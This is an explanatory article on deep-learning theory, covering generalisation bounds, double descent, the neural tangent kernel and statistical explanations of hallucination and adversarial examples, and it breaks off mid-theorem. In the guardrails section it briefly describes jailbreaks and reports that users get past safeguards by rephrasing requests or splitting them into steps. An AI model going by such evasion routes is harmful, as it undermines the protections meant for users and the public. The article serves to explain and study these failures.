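# What deep-learning theory explains about hallucination and adversarial examples, and why engineers rely on guardrails

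## Generalisation, hallucination and adversarial examples defined

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting artificial neural networks to examples instead of writing rules by hand. It produced today's everyday chatbots, image recognisers and coding assistants. These systems handle most inputs well, but two kinds of failure persist. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, sometimes produce fluent, confident-sounding falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. Many kinds of network also make mistakes when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Theorists can partly explain both failures. Meanwhile, engineers rely mostly on guardrails, which are safeguards they justify by testing rather than proof.

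### Training and generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, most of them known as weights. An input, such as the brightness values of a photograph, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, transforms it and passes on the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine them into faces. These features emerge as training adjusts the weights, without a programmer writing them in.

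Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break training down into four ingredients. There is an architecture, meaning a function f(x; θ) in which θ stands for all the parameters. There is a dataset of n examples, each an input x with its right answer y. There is a loss L(θ), a single number that is high when the network's outputs on the dataset are bad. And there is a rule for updating the parameters, usually some form of gradient descent:

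θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Training starts from random parameters. At each step t, the computer calculates the gradient ∇L, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. After enough repetitions, the loss is low. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and every gradient in this process. However, the parts of the process interact in ways too complicated to follow.

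Theorists describe the source of a network's examples as a data distribution, which gives a probability for each possible example. Nobody knows this distribution, and developers have only the samples they collected from it. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the average error on new examples from the same distribution, and developers estimate it on examples they kept out of training. A network generalises when its test error is low. A low training error is not enough, because a table that stores every training photograph with its label makes no training errors but cannot label a new photograph.

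Test error is an average, so a network can have a very low test error and still fail badly on some rare kind of input. It also measures performance only on inputs from the training distribution, so a low test error does not guarantee good performance on inputs from elsewhere or inputs chosen to cause a mistake.

### How developers make a language model

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

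Developers train such a model in two stages. First, in pretraining, they run it over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, with a loss called cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss on it is about 0.69; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. This stage produces the base model and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that no statement in the pretraining text is labelled true or false. Cross-entropy measures how well the model matches the distribution of text, and an invented date, a token or two in a document of thousands, barely affects it.

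Matching a distribution tends to produce calibration, which means that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers agree with how often those answers are correct. If a calibrated model gives many answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the answer. Post-training can reduce hallucination, but it can also damage the calibration that pretraining produced.

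### Hallucination and confabulation

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. Their prompt, sent on 11 May 2025, told the model to respond with a day and month only if it knew. On three separate attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

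A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the separate histories of the two parts of this definition. The word first referred to machine translations that were unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, hallucination came to mean factual error in general.

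The two meanings can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This is true of the real world but contradicts the passage, so it is a hallucination only if the passage is the standard. Liu and colleagues would require anyone who measures hallucination to specify a reference that settles what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that reference. Claims that the reference cannot settle count as unknown, though a summarisation researcher might well count them as hallucinations. Two teams using different definitions can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same outputs.

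In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define confabulations as hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random draws. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, the model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring wrong one. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained a common misconception, and from systematic failures of reasoning.

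The birthday answers are clearly confabulation, but other errors are harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, never the correct 1. The answers varied, as they do in confabulation, but the fault seems systematic, because the model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, and not as letters. A detector that looks for changing answers might catch this error, but that would not show that a missing fact caused it.

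A model can also decline to answer, which is abstention, and any count of hallucinations depends heavily on how often it does so. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

Judged by right answers alone, the two are nearly equal. One of them produces almost three times as many false statements.

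### Adversarial examples

Hallucination needs no attacker. Adversarial examples are deliberate, and for images they have a precise definition. Let h be a classifier, a network that assigns each input a label, and let x be an input whose right label is y. Fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make. An adversarial example for x is an input x′ such that

h(x) = y,  ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε  and  h(x′) ≠ y.

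*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that a classifier gets wrong, although it lies within distance ε of an input x that the classifier gets right. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added faint noise to it.

The symbol ‖·‖ stands for a distance, and the choice of distance determines which changes the attacker may make. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the budget limits the change to each pixel value. With ε = 8/255, every value may move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) also considers attacks that alter only a few pixels, by any amount, where ε is the number of pixels. A network that withstands one of these attacks may still fail under another.

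A further assumption is that the correct label for x′ is still y. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) distinguishes three definitions in common use. The first counts any change in the classifier's prediction, the second counts a prediction that differs from the true label of x, and the third counts a prediction that differs from the true label of x′. If the classifier was right about x, the first two are equivalent. The third then differs from them only when the perturbation has changed what the picture shows, which researchers can seldom check because nobody has labelled the perturbed pictures. Small perturbation budgets make it reasonable to assume that the label is unchanged.

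Robust accuracy is measured as the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within the budget. It differs from test accuracy in that each example is replaced by the worst version of it that an attacker can find. An ordinary image network with 95% test accuracy can have a robust accuracy near zero. Because researchers may later find a stronger attack, the measured value is at best an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

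Text does not fit this scheme well, because a small edit such as inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes finding a workable and meaningful neighbourhood of a text as an open problem. A looser definition is therefore more useful for language models. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers to count any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is a small change to a clean input. This definition includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round restrictions on a model's output. However, the frequency of adversarial examples no longer has a clear meaning under this definition, because there is no limit on the size of the change to hold fixed.

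### Guardrails

A guardrail is a safeguard in or around a model that is justified by testing. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) list the usual forms: banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, a second model that judges the first one's output, and monitors that can stop a program as it acts. They ask anyone who offers such a safeguard to distinguish between proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested expectations. Most safeguards on deployed models have measured reliability at best. The US standards institute NIST (2025) writes that developers tend to adopt defences against attacks on machine learning because the defences appear to work in practice, and warns that new attack techniques may defeat them.

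One simple guardrail against hallucination is to ask a model each question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using the model itself to judge whether its answers agreed. Going by the published scores, the check cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA from about 28% to about 9%, but it also cut the right answers from 71% to 61%. It would probably have caught the birthday dates, but it cannot catch a misconception that the model repeats every time.

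The common guardrail against hostile inputs is a filter that scans the model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that users can still sometimes get past current safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

### What an explanation could deliver

An explanation of hallucination or adversarial examples could show why the failure exists, predict how often it will occur in a given model, and identify a change that would remove it. An explanation can do one of these without doing the others.

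OpenAI offers an analogy that explains well why hallucinations occur. Suppose developers label millions of pet photographs with each animal's birthday and train a network to predict the birthday from the photograph. Nothing in a photograph reveals a birthday, so the network will make errors however advanced it is. The same reasoning applies when a language model is asked for Kalai's birthday and its training text never mentioned it, and Kalai and colleagues have turned this reasoning into a proof about rare facts. But the analogy does not give the rate at which DeepSeek-V3 hallucinates in use. That depends on how many questions concern such facts, how often the training text stated them, and how readily the model declines to answer. For adversarial examples, the equivalent prediction would be the share of inputs that have one within a stated limit on perturbation size.

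A remedy must leave the model useful, because otherwise the requirement is trivial to meet. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Likewise, no perturbation can change the output of a classifier that gives every image the same label. Engineers can also find a remedy, such as a guardrail, without explaining the failure, and they may understand why a failure exists but have nothing they can change to fix it.

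Researchers in the field ask for much the same. Liu and colleagues want to know whether language models can ever stop hallucinating, whether they will hallucinate at a predictable rate, and what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced. The question about the rate is the hardest of the three to answer by argument alone, because a predicted rate can be compared with a measured one. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, hold that it should make predictions that experiments can check, be useful to engineers, and be explicit about what it cannot describe. They also concede that theory plays little role in everyday deep-learning practice.

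## What the theory of generalisation explains and where it stops

Theorists now have good explanations for much of what seemed paradoxical ten years ago about the usually low test error of neural networks. But these explanations concern average error on the training distribution, which leaves out most of what matters about hallucination and adversarial examples.

### A classical bound for a network with 11 million parameters

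Classical theory starts from the set H of all functions that a network could compute, one for each setting of its parameters. For a single function h fixed in advance, training error is an average over n independent examples, so it is close to test error for the same reason that a large opinion poll is close to the opinion of the whole population. But training picks h after seeing the examples, and with enough functions to pick from, it may end up with one that fits the examples by luck. Theorists got round this by requiring the two errors to agree for every function in H at once, which they call uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples,

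|test error(h) − training error(h)| ≤ B  for every h in H.

The guarantee then covers whichever function training picks. The price is that B grows with the richness of H.

One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the functions in H can label in every possible way. For networks of the common ReLU type, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give the resulting bound as proportional to depth × width / √n. Take a network with 11 layers of 1,000 units each, which has about 11 million weights, and train it on 50,000 images. Leaving out constant factors,

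B ≈ 11 × 1,000 / √50,000 ≈ 49.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee that test error is at most 49 above training error is vacuous. By the same formula, reducing B to 1 would take 121 million images, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 12 billion.

Another measure, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of the best function in H at matching coin flips. Replace the labels of the n training inputs with random signs σᵢ = ±1, let h output ±1 as well, and compute

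R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

If H always contains a function that matches every random label, R(H) is 1. The bound on test error is roughly training error plus R(H), so it is useful only if the network cannot fit random labels. Anyone with a network and a dataset can check this by training on random labels.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, checked it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They replaced every label with a random one and trained ordinary image networks with unchanged settings. These are their results without explicit regularisation (standard measures against overfitting, such as penalising large weights):

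| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised labels unrelated to the pictures, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the correct labels. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories. The Rademacher complexity R(H) is therefore close to 1 for such networks, and the resulting bound on their test error is close to 100%.

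Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + p parameters can fit any labels on n inputs of p numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 parameters are enough, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

The experiment was a problem for other explanations besides the two bounds. The small Inception network had the same architecture, training procedure and number of examples in both runs, but its test accuracy was 86% after training on true labels and 10% after training on random ones. An explanation that refers only to those three things cannot account for the difference. Explicit regularisation does not account for it either, since adding it raised test accuracy with true labels from 86% to only 89%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that a proof that gradient descent drives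 the training loss to zero may reveal nothing about generalisation, because this happens on random labels too.

### The argument against uniform convergence

Many theorists responded by narrowing H to the functions that gradient descent is likely to reach. They replaced parameter counts with measures of weight size, such as the distance between the trained weights and their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter tested these newer bounds on five-layer networks trained to read handwritten digits. As the training set size n grew, test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, but the bounds rose as n^0.68. Doubling the data cut test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by 60%. These networks updated their weights on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

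They then proved that in some cases no narrowing of H can help. In their simplest example, each input has a few signal coordinates, which depend only on the label, and a very large number of random noise coordinates. Gradient descent produces a linear classifier whose score is the sum of two contributions:

- The signal coordinates contribute 4 in the right direction on every input.
- The noise coordinates contribute about 32 in the right direction on a training example, because training added that example's own noise to the weights. On a new example, whose noise is unrelated to the weights, they contribute almost nothing.

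Training examples therefore score about 36 and new ones about 4, and the classifier gets nearly all of them right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes their scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was just as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence has to cover typical datasets paired with typical classifiers, including this pair, where the test error is near 0 and the error on the reversed dataset is 100%. This forces B to be close to 1, even if H contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces, all of which have tiny test errors.

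The theorem concerns particular constructed problems and does not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation. It is also consistent with the classical result that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, uniform convergence can still fail for one algorithm on one distribution, which is the case that needs explaining. Still, few theorists now expect the classical approach to lead to a full explanation, and the more successful replies take a different approach.

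### Double descent and benign overfitting

In many networks, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model gains parameters. This pattern is called double descent. The first fall and the rise form the U-shaped curve that statistics textbooks long taught, in which error falls while the model picks up real patterns and rises once it starts to fit noise. The peak comes around the point where the model first becomes able to fit the training data exactly.

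Linear regression is enough to see why. Consider a model with d features, each with an adjustable weight, fitted to n noisy data points. When d is well below n, no choice of weights fits every point, and much of the noise averages out. When d equals n, exactly one choice fits every point, and the fit has to contort to pass through all the noise. When d exceeds n, infinitely many choices fit perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest weights overall. Adding features can only reduce the overall size of those weights, so the fit becomes less contorted.

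Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the double descent curve with a linear model in which every feature is the right answer plus independent noise. Spreading the weight over more such features averages out the noise. Wilson also notes that physicists described double descent in 1989. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the second descent to well-chosen inductive biases, meaning preferences for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It adds that other combinations of data and bias can produce curves with any number of peaks.

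The related puzzle of benign overfitting is that a model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well. Wilson's example is a polynomial of order 150, fitted by minimising

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ²,  with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If γ is 2, the penalty on the tenth-order coefficient is 1,024 times the penalty on the constant term. Given points on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is a straight line, because that is the cheapest way to match them. Given pure noise, it uses the expensive high-order terms and fits the noise too. This polynomial can fit random labels, just as Inception can, and it does not overfit structured data.

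Overfitting becomes less benign as label noise increases. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks always reached zero training error, but their test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The networks still learned the remaining signal while memorising the noise, but the memorising reduced their accuracy on the test set.

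### The neural tangent kernel

The most exact theory so far applies to very wide networks. Consider one step of gradient descent on a single training example x′ with right answer y′, using the squared loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². The step changes the parameters by −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′), where the gradient is with respect to the parameters. To first order, the network's output on some other input x then changes by

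−η (f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′),  where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one input changes the prediction for another. In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights move. But if the width goes to infinity with the usual scaling of the initial weights, each weight moves so little that K stays fixed throughout training. The network then behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters, and theorists can write down the trained function without training the network. Simon and colleagues describe how theorists can also predict the network's average test error on a given task, including double descent, and how these predictions match experiments.

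The fixed kernel leaves out the network's ability to learn features. In this "lazy" regime, the hidden layers hardly change, so a network cannot develop the edge detectors and face detectors that make it useful, and the theory overestimates how many examples real networks need. Theorists have since found that shrinking the final layer's weights in proportion to 1/width, instead of 1/√width, gives a different infinite-width limit in which features do change. The mathematics of this "rich" regime is much harder, and there is no general formula for its test error.

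### Counting bits instead of parameters

A further reply keeps the idea of a guarantee but drops the requirement to treat every function in H alike. Before seeing the data, assign each function a probability P(h), with the total at most 1. For any single function, the chance that test error exceeds training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²), by a standard inequality. Now give each function its own share δP(h) of the total allowed failure probability δ, and solve exp(−2nt²) = δP(h) for t. The shares add up to no more than δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every function satisfies

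test error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ].

The size of H no longer appears. If P(h) halves with every extra bit in the shortest description of h, then ln 1/P(h) is about 0.69 times the length of that description in bits. The size of a compressed file of the trained network is an upper limit on that length.

For the network with 11 million parameters stored at 32 bits each, the file has 352 million bits and the second term is about 49, so the bound is as vacuous as before. With 50,000 images, the term drops below 1 if the file is compressed to less than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, which is some 2,400 times smaller than the original. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used compression to guarantee, with at least 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

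Unlike the classical bounds, this one also distinguishes real labels from random ones. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that has memorised them must contain at least that much, give or take a constant, so the second term is at least 1.07 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a whole distribution Q of acceptable networks. If many nearby parameter settings work equally well, there is no need to specify one of them exactly, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P replaces ln 1/P(h) and is often much smaller. According to Wilson, theorists have adapted bounds of this family to language models with billions of parameters, although the cross-entropy loss has no upper limit and successive tokens in a text are not independent. The resulting bounds on average loss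 for new text are non-vacuous, and some become tighter as models grow.

These bounds certify a network after training but do not explain why training produced a network that compresses so well. They also apply only to networks that compress well. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the weights contain a lot of random noise, which cannot be compressed. The classifier still generalises well, so compressibility is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous for this classifier. Deleting the noise would give a simpler classifier with a good guarantee, but that guarantee would not cover the original.

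### The bias towards simple functions

Most of these replies depend on the assumption that, among all the functions that fit the data, training tends to produce a simple one. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Theorists can solve the training of deep linear networks, which are ordinary networks without the nonlinear step, and these learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Nonlinear networks often behave similarly, fitting simpler functions early in training. Larger networks also tend to end up more compressible than smaller ones.

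It is less clear where the bias comes from. Wilson mostly rejects the common explanation that it comes from gradient descent, especially from the randomness of estimating the gradient on small batches of examples. He cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameter settings at random until they found one with a low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which suggests that functions that generalise take up far more of the parameter space than functions that merely memorise. The experiment shows that decent generalisation does not require a bias from the optimiser, but it does not settle what happens in large networks, where random sampling is far too slow.

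Nobody has established what "simple" means here, either. One popular candidate is flatness, the property that small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. But Huang and Deng (2027) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that multiplying the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by ten and dividing those of the next by ten changes the measured flatness without changing the function. Simon and colleagues list weight size, circuit size and description length as other candidates, and regard the question as open.

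Wilson draws the bolder conclusion from the same body of work that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". On this view, overparameterisation, benign overfitting and double descent all follow from combining a flexible set of functions with a mild preference for simple ones. They also occur in polynomials and other older models, and decades-old bounds describe them.

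This seems right for those three phenomena. If a polynomial shows the same behaviour, that behaviour is not unique to neural networks. But Wilson's argument leaves part of the puzzle open, because somebody wrote the polynomial's preference for simplicity into the loss by hand, while a neural network's preference emerges from its architecture and training. Wilson calls the reason why larger networks prefer simplicity more strongly "a fascinating open question". Wilson also lists features that do set neural networks apart, including their ability to learn a useful measure of similarity between inputs and the range of tasks that one architecture can handle.

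### Learning mechanics and the theory papers of 2026

Simon and colleagues address a question Wilson leaves open: how training produces such results. They argue that a theory of the training process is emerging and propose calling it "learning mechanics", by analogy with mechanics in physics. They offer five lines of evidence.

| Line of evidence | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Deep linear networks and fixed-kernel networks | No general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its parameters and its data |
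| Limits of infinite size | The split between lazy and rich training | Whether real networks are approximations to infinite ones |
| Simple empirical laws | Test loss falls as a power of computing effort, data and network size | Nobody can reliably predict the exponents in advance |
| Understanding of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | Engineers can tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one | Why this works so well at practical widths |
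| Universal phenomena | Networks of different designs develop similar internal representations | The answer depends on how researchers measure similarity |

Some of this theory predicts how training behaves. Suppose the loss near a minimum is a parabola with curvature λ. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more once λ exceeds 2/η. In experiments that compute each gradient on the full dataset, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays there, and training continues without diverging. Theorists have worked out why, and their equations closely match the measured path of the weights. Engineers also save money by reusing the learning rate.

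All five lines concern aggregate quantities such as average loss. Simon and colleagues choose this deliberately because they prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case, which makes sense given how badly worst-case bounds did in the 2010s.

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) is the most ambitious of the newer papers and has the same target. It extends the tangent kernel to networks whose kernel changes during training. Litman and Guo add up the kernel's effect over the whole run and split the space of training outputs into a "signal channel", where training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", where it did not. They prove that error left in the reservoir does not affect the network's output for any input outside the training set. Within the signal channel, consistent patterns accumulate in proportion to training time,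 while the random part of the updates accumulates only with its square root. In their account, benign overfitting is noise lying in the reservoir, and double descent is noise moving between the two parts as the network grows. The account also covers grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later.

In one of their experiments the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, far beyond the lazy regime, and their formula used the changes in the training outputs to predict the changes in the test outputs with a correlation of 0.991. They also derived a small change to a standard optimiser that made grokking happen five times sooner. This is a considerable advance on the fixed kernel. But the calculation needs the kernel along the actual training run, so it explains a network's test error but does not predict it from the data and the architecture.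 The error it explains is still the average over new examples.

Two other works from 2026 mainly provide context for these results. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, derives new bounds on the gap between training and test loss from measures of entropy, and treats every learning task as estimating a conditional distribution, the probabilities of the possible answers given the input. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, surveys the field and finds that each theory describes a real mechanism under its own assumptions. Zhao includes robustness among the questions that do not reduce to the classical ones of what networks can represent, how they train and how they generalise. In a still more recent review, Huang and Deng describe the understanding of how large networks generalise as incomplete.

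### From average error to the two failures

Suppose that all this work succeeded completely and theorists could predict the test error of any network to three decimal places. For adversarial examples they would still be predicting the wrong quantity. With 1{…} standing for 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise,

test error = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} ]

adversarial error = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ].

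The maximum in the second line ranges over inputs that may have no probability of occurring naturally, and such inputs contribute nothing to the first line. Take inputs with two coordinates, where the first is +1 or −1 according to the label and the second is always 0. A classifier that computes the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ has a test error of exactly zero. Lowering x₂ by 0.02 turns a score of 1 into −1. No theorem that limits only test error can exclude this classifier, because its test error is already perfect. Excluding it takes some further fact about which of the many perfect classifiers training selects, or training examples that show what happens when x₂ varies. (Training for robustness does turn out to need more data.)

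Nagarajan and Kolter found something close to this in a trained network. They placed two classes of points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a wide two-layer network to tell them apart. Its test error fell steadily as they added training data. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and the network misclassified every moved point, even when there were some 60,000. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because moving a point to the other sphere changes its correct label. But they show that a network can have low average error and still make many errors close to its training data. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple at large scale but full of tiny irregularities, which random test points almost never hit, though an attacker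 who chooses points deliberately could.

A language model can generalise perfectly and still hallucinate, because its training loss measures the probability it gives to text that people wrote, not whether the text it generates is true. Suppose the text gives a person's birthday, and nothing the model has learned makes any of the 365 dates more likely than another. The lowest achievable average loss on the date is ln 365, about 5.9, and a model attains it by giving every date a probability of 1/365. This model is calibrated and has the same expected loss on new people as on those in its training data, but the dates it generates are wrong 364 times in 365. Replying "I don't know" would avoid the error, but minimising the loss makes that reply likely only to the extent that it appears in the training text, and people who do not know a birthday seldom write about it.

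Likelihood also does not separate truth from popular error. If 70% of the documents on a question repeat a misconception, the model with the best possible test loss gives the misconception a probability of about 70%. Qi's description of learning as the estimation of a conditional distribution fits both cases well, since the model has correctly estimated a distribution of human writing. The non-vacuous bounds for language models have the same limitation, because a guarantee on the average loss per token does not guarantee any share of true statements.

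Both failures also depend on facts about the data that no theory yet describes. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all conceivable datasets. Networks therefore succeed because natural images and texts have some special structure, and predicting how often they fail would require taking that structure into account. For hallucination, the relevant structure would include how many facts the training text states only once. For adversarial examples, it would include how far apart the classes lie and which patterns separate them.

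*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) represents data by simple grammars in which small elements combine into larger ones, as strokes form letters and letters form words. For such data, the number of examples a generative model needs grows only as a power of the number of dimensions, whereas in general it grows exponentially. The grammars also predict an abrupt transition in how these models generate samples, which Favero and co-workers confirmed with real images and text. This is good evidence that natural data have a layered structure, but it does not bear on which statements in a text are true.

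Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will eventually provide rigorous foundations for work on AI safety, but they do not name hallucination or adversarial examples in any of their ten open directions. The second direction is a theory of natural data. The others are solvable models of nonlinear learning, the kind of simplicity that training favours, a definition of features, the status of infinite limits, the elimination of hyperparameters, the exponents of the power laws, the role of curvature, the choice of optimiser, and the similarity of representations across networks.

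## Hallucination as a statistical error

A model can have the lowest achievable loss and still invent birthdays, because it must spread its probability over dates that nothing in its training text distinguishes. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, formalised this in a theorem about how often this happens. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues generalised the theorem and added a separate argument about why post-training does not remove the problem. This is probably the best-developed explanation of hallucination, and it is precise enough for readers to work out where it stops applying.

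### Estimating what the training text left out

Kalai and Vempala study factoids, which are arbitrary, plausible pieces of information that may be true or false. Their main example is a report that one Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a place called Salumeria last Tuesday because of its good reviews. No rule settles whether such a report is true, whereas the rules of arithmetic do settle whether 572 is less than 120,523. They place their factoids in a simplified world:

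- Each of the n training documents is an independent draw from one unchanging source.
- A document contains at most one factoid, which is always true.
- False factoids greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all factoids that do not appear there are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

This world has no errors in the training text, no outdated pages and no misleading prompts, so any remaining hallucination must have another cause.

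The central quantity is the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is one the training data never contained. Nobody can measure it directly, since that would take a list of the missing facts. But Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

estimated missing mass = (number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data) / n

To see why this works, remove one document at random and look for its fact in the others. The search fails only if the fact appeared exactly once, so the share of these singletons is the rate at which one more document brings something new. If ten documents contain the facts A, A, A, A, B, B, C, D, E and F, there are four singletons and the estimate is 40%. Averaged over possible training sets, the estimate and the missing mass are

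Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹  and  Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))ⁿ,

where p(y) is the probability that a document states fact y. These differ by at most 1/n. For a single training set the error of the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, whatever the distribution.

The errors come from facts the model never saw in training. Singletons, the facts it saw once, are only evidence about those missing facts. A model can memorise a singleton, and the theorem does not imply that it will get it wrong.

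### Why calibration leads to invention

The same fact can be worded in many ways, so Kalai and Vempala define calibration for statements rather than tokens. Let g(y) be the probability that the model generates factoid y, and let each group contain all the factoids with the same g(y). The model is calibrated if the average of p(y) in every group equals the g(y) that the group shares. This is a weak requirement, since a model that generates every factoid equally often meets it, as does a perfect copy of the source. Miscalibration is the largest difference, over all sets of factoids, between a set's probability under g and its probability under p after p is averaged within each group.

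Now suppose that the missing mass is 30%. A calibrated model must put nearly 30% of its own probability on unseen factoids. Averaging within groups could in principle shift some of that probability onto factoids from the training data, but there are so few of these compared with the unseen ones that hardly any moves. Under regularity the model also cannot tell which unseen factoids are true. The true ones therefore get only a tiny share of the 30%, and nearly all of the rest is hallucination. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of training sets,

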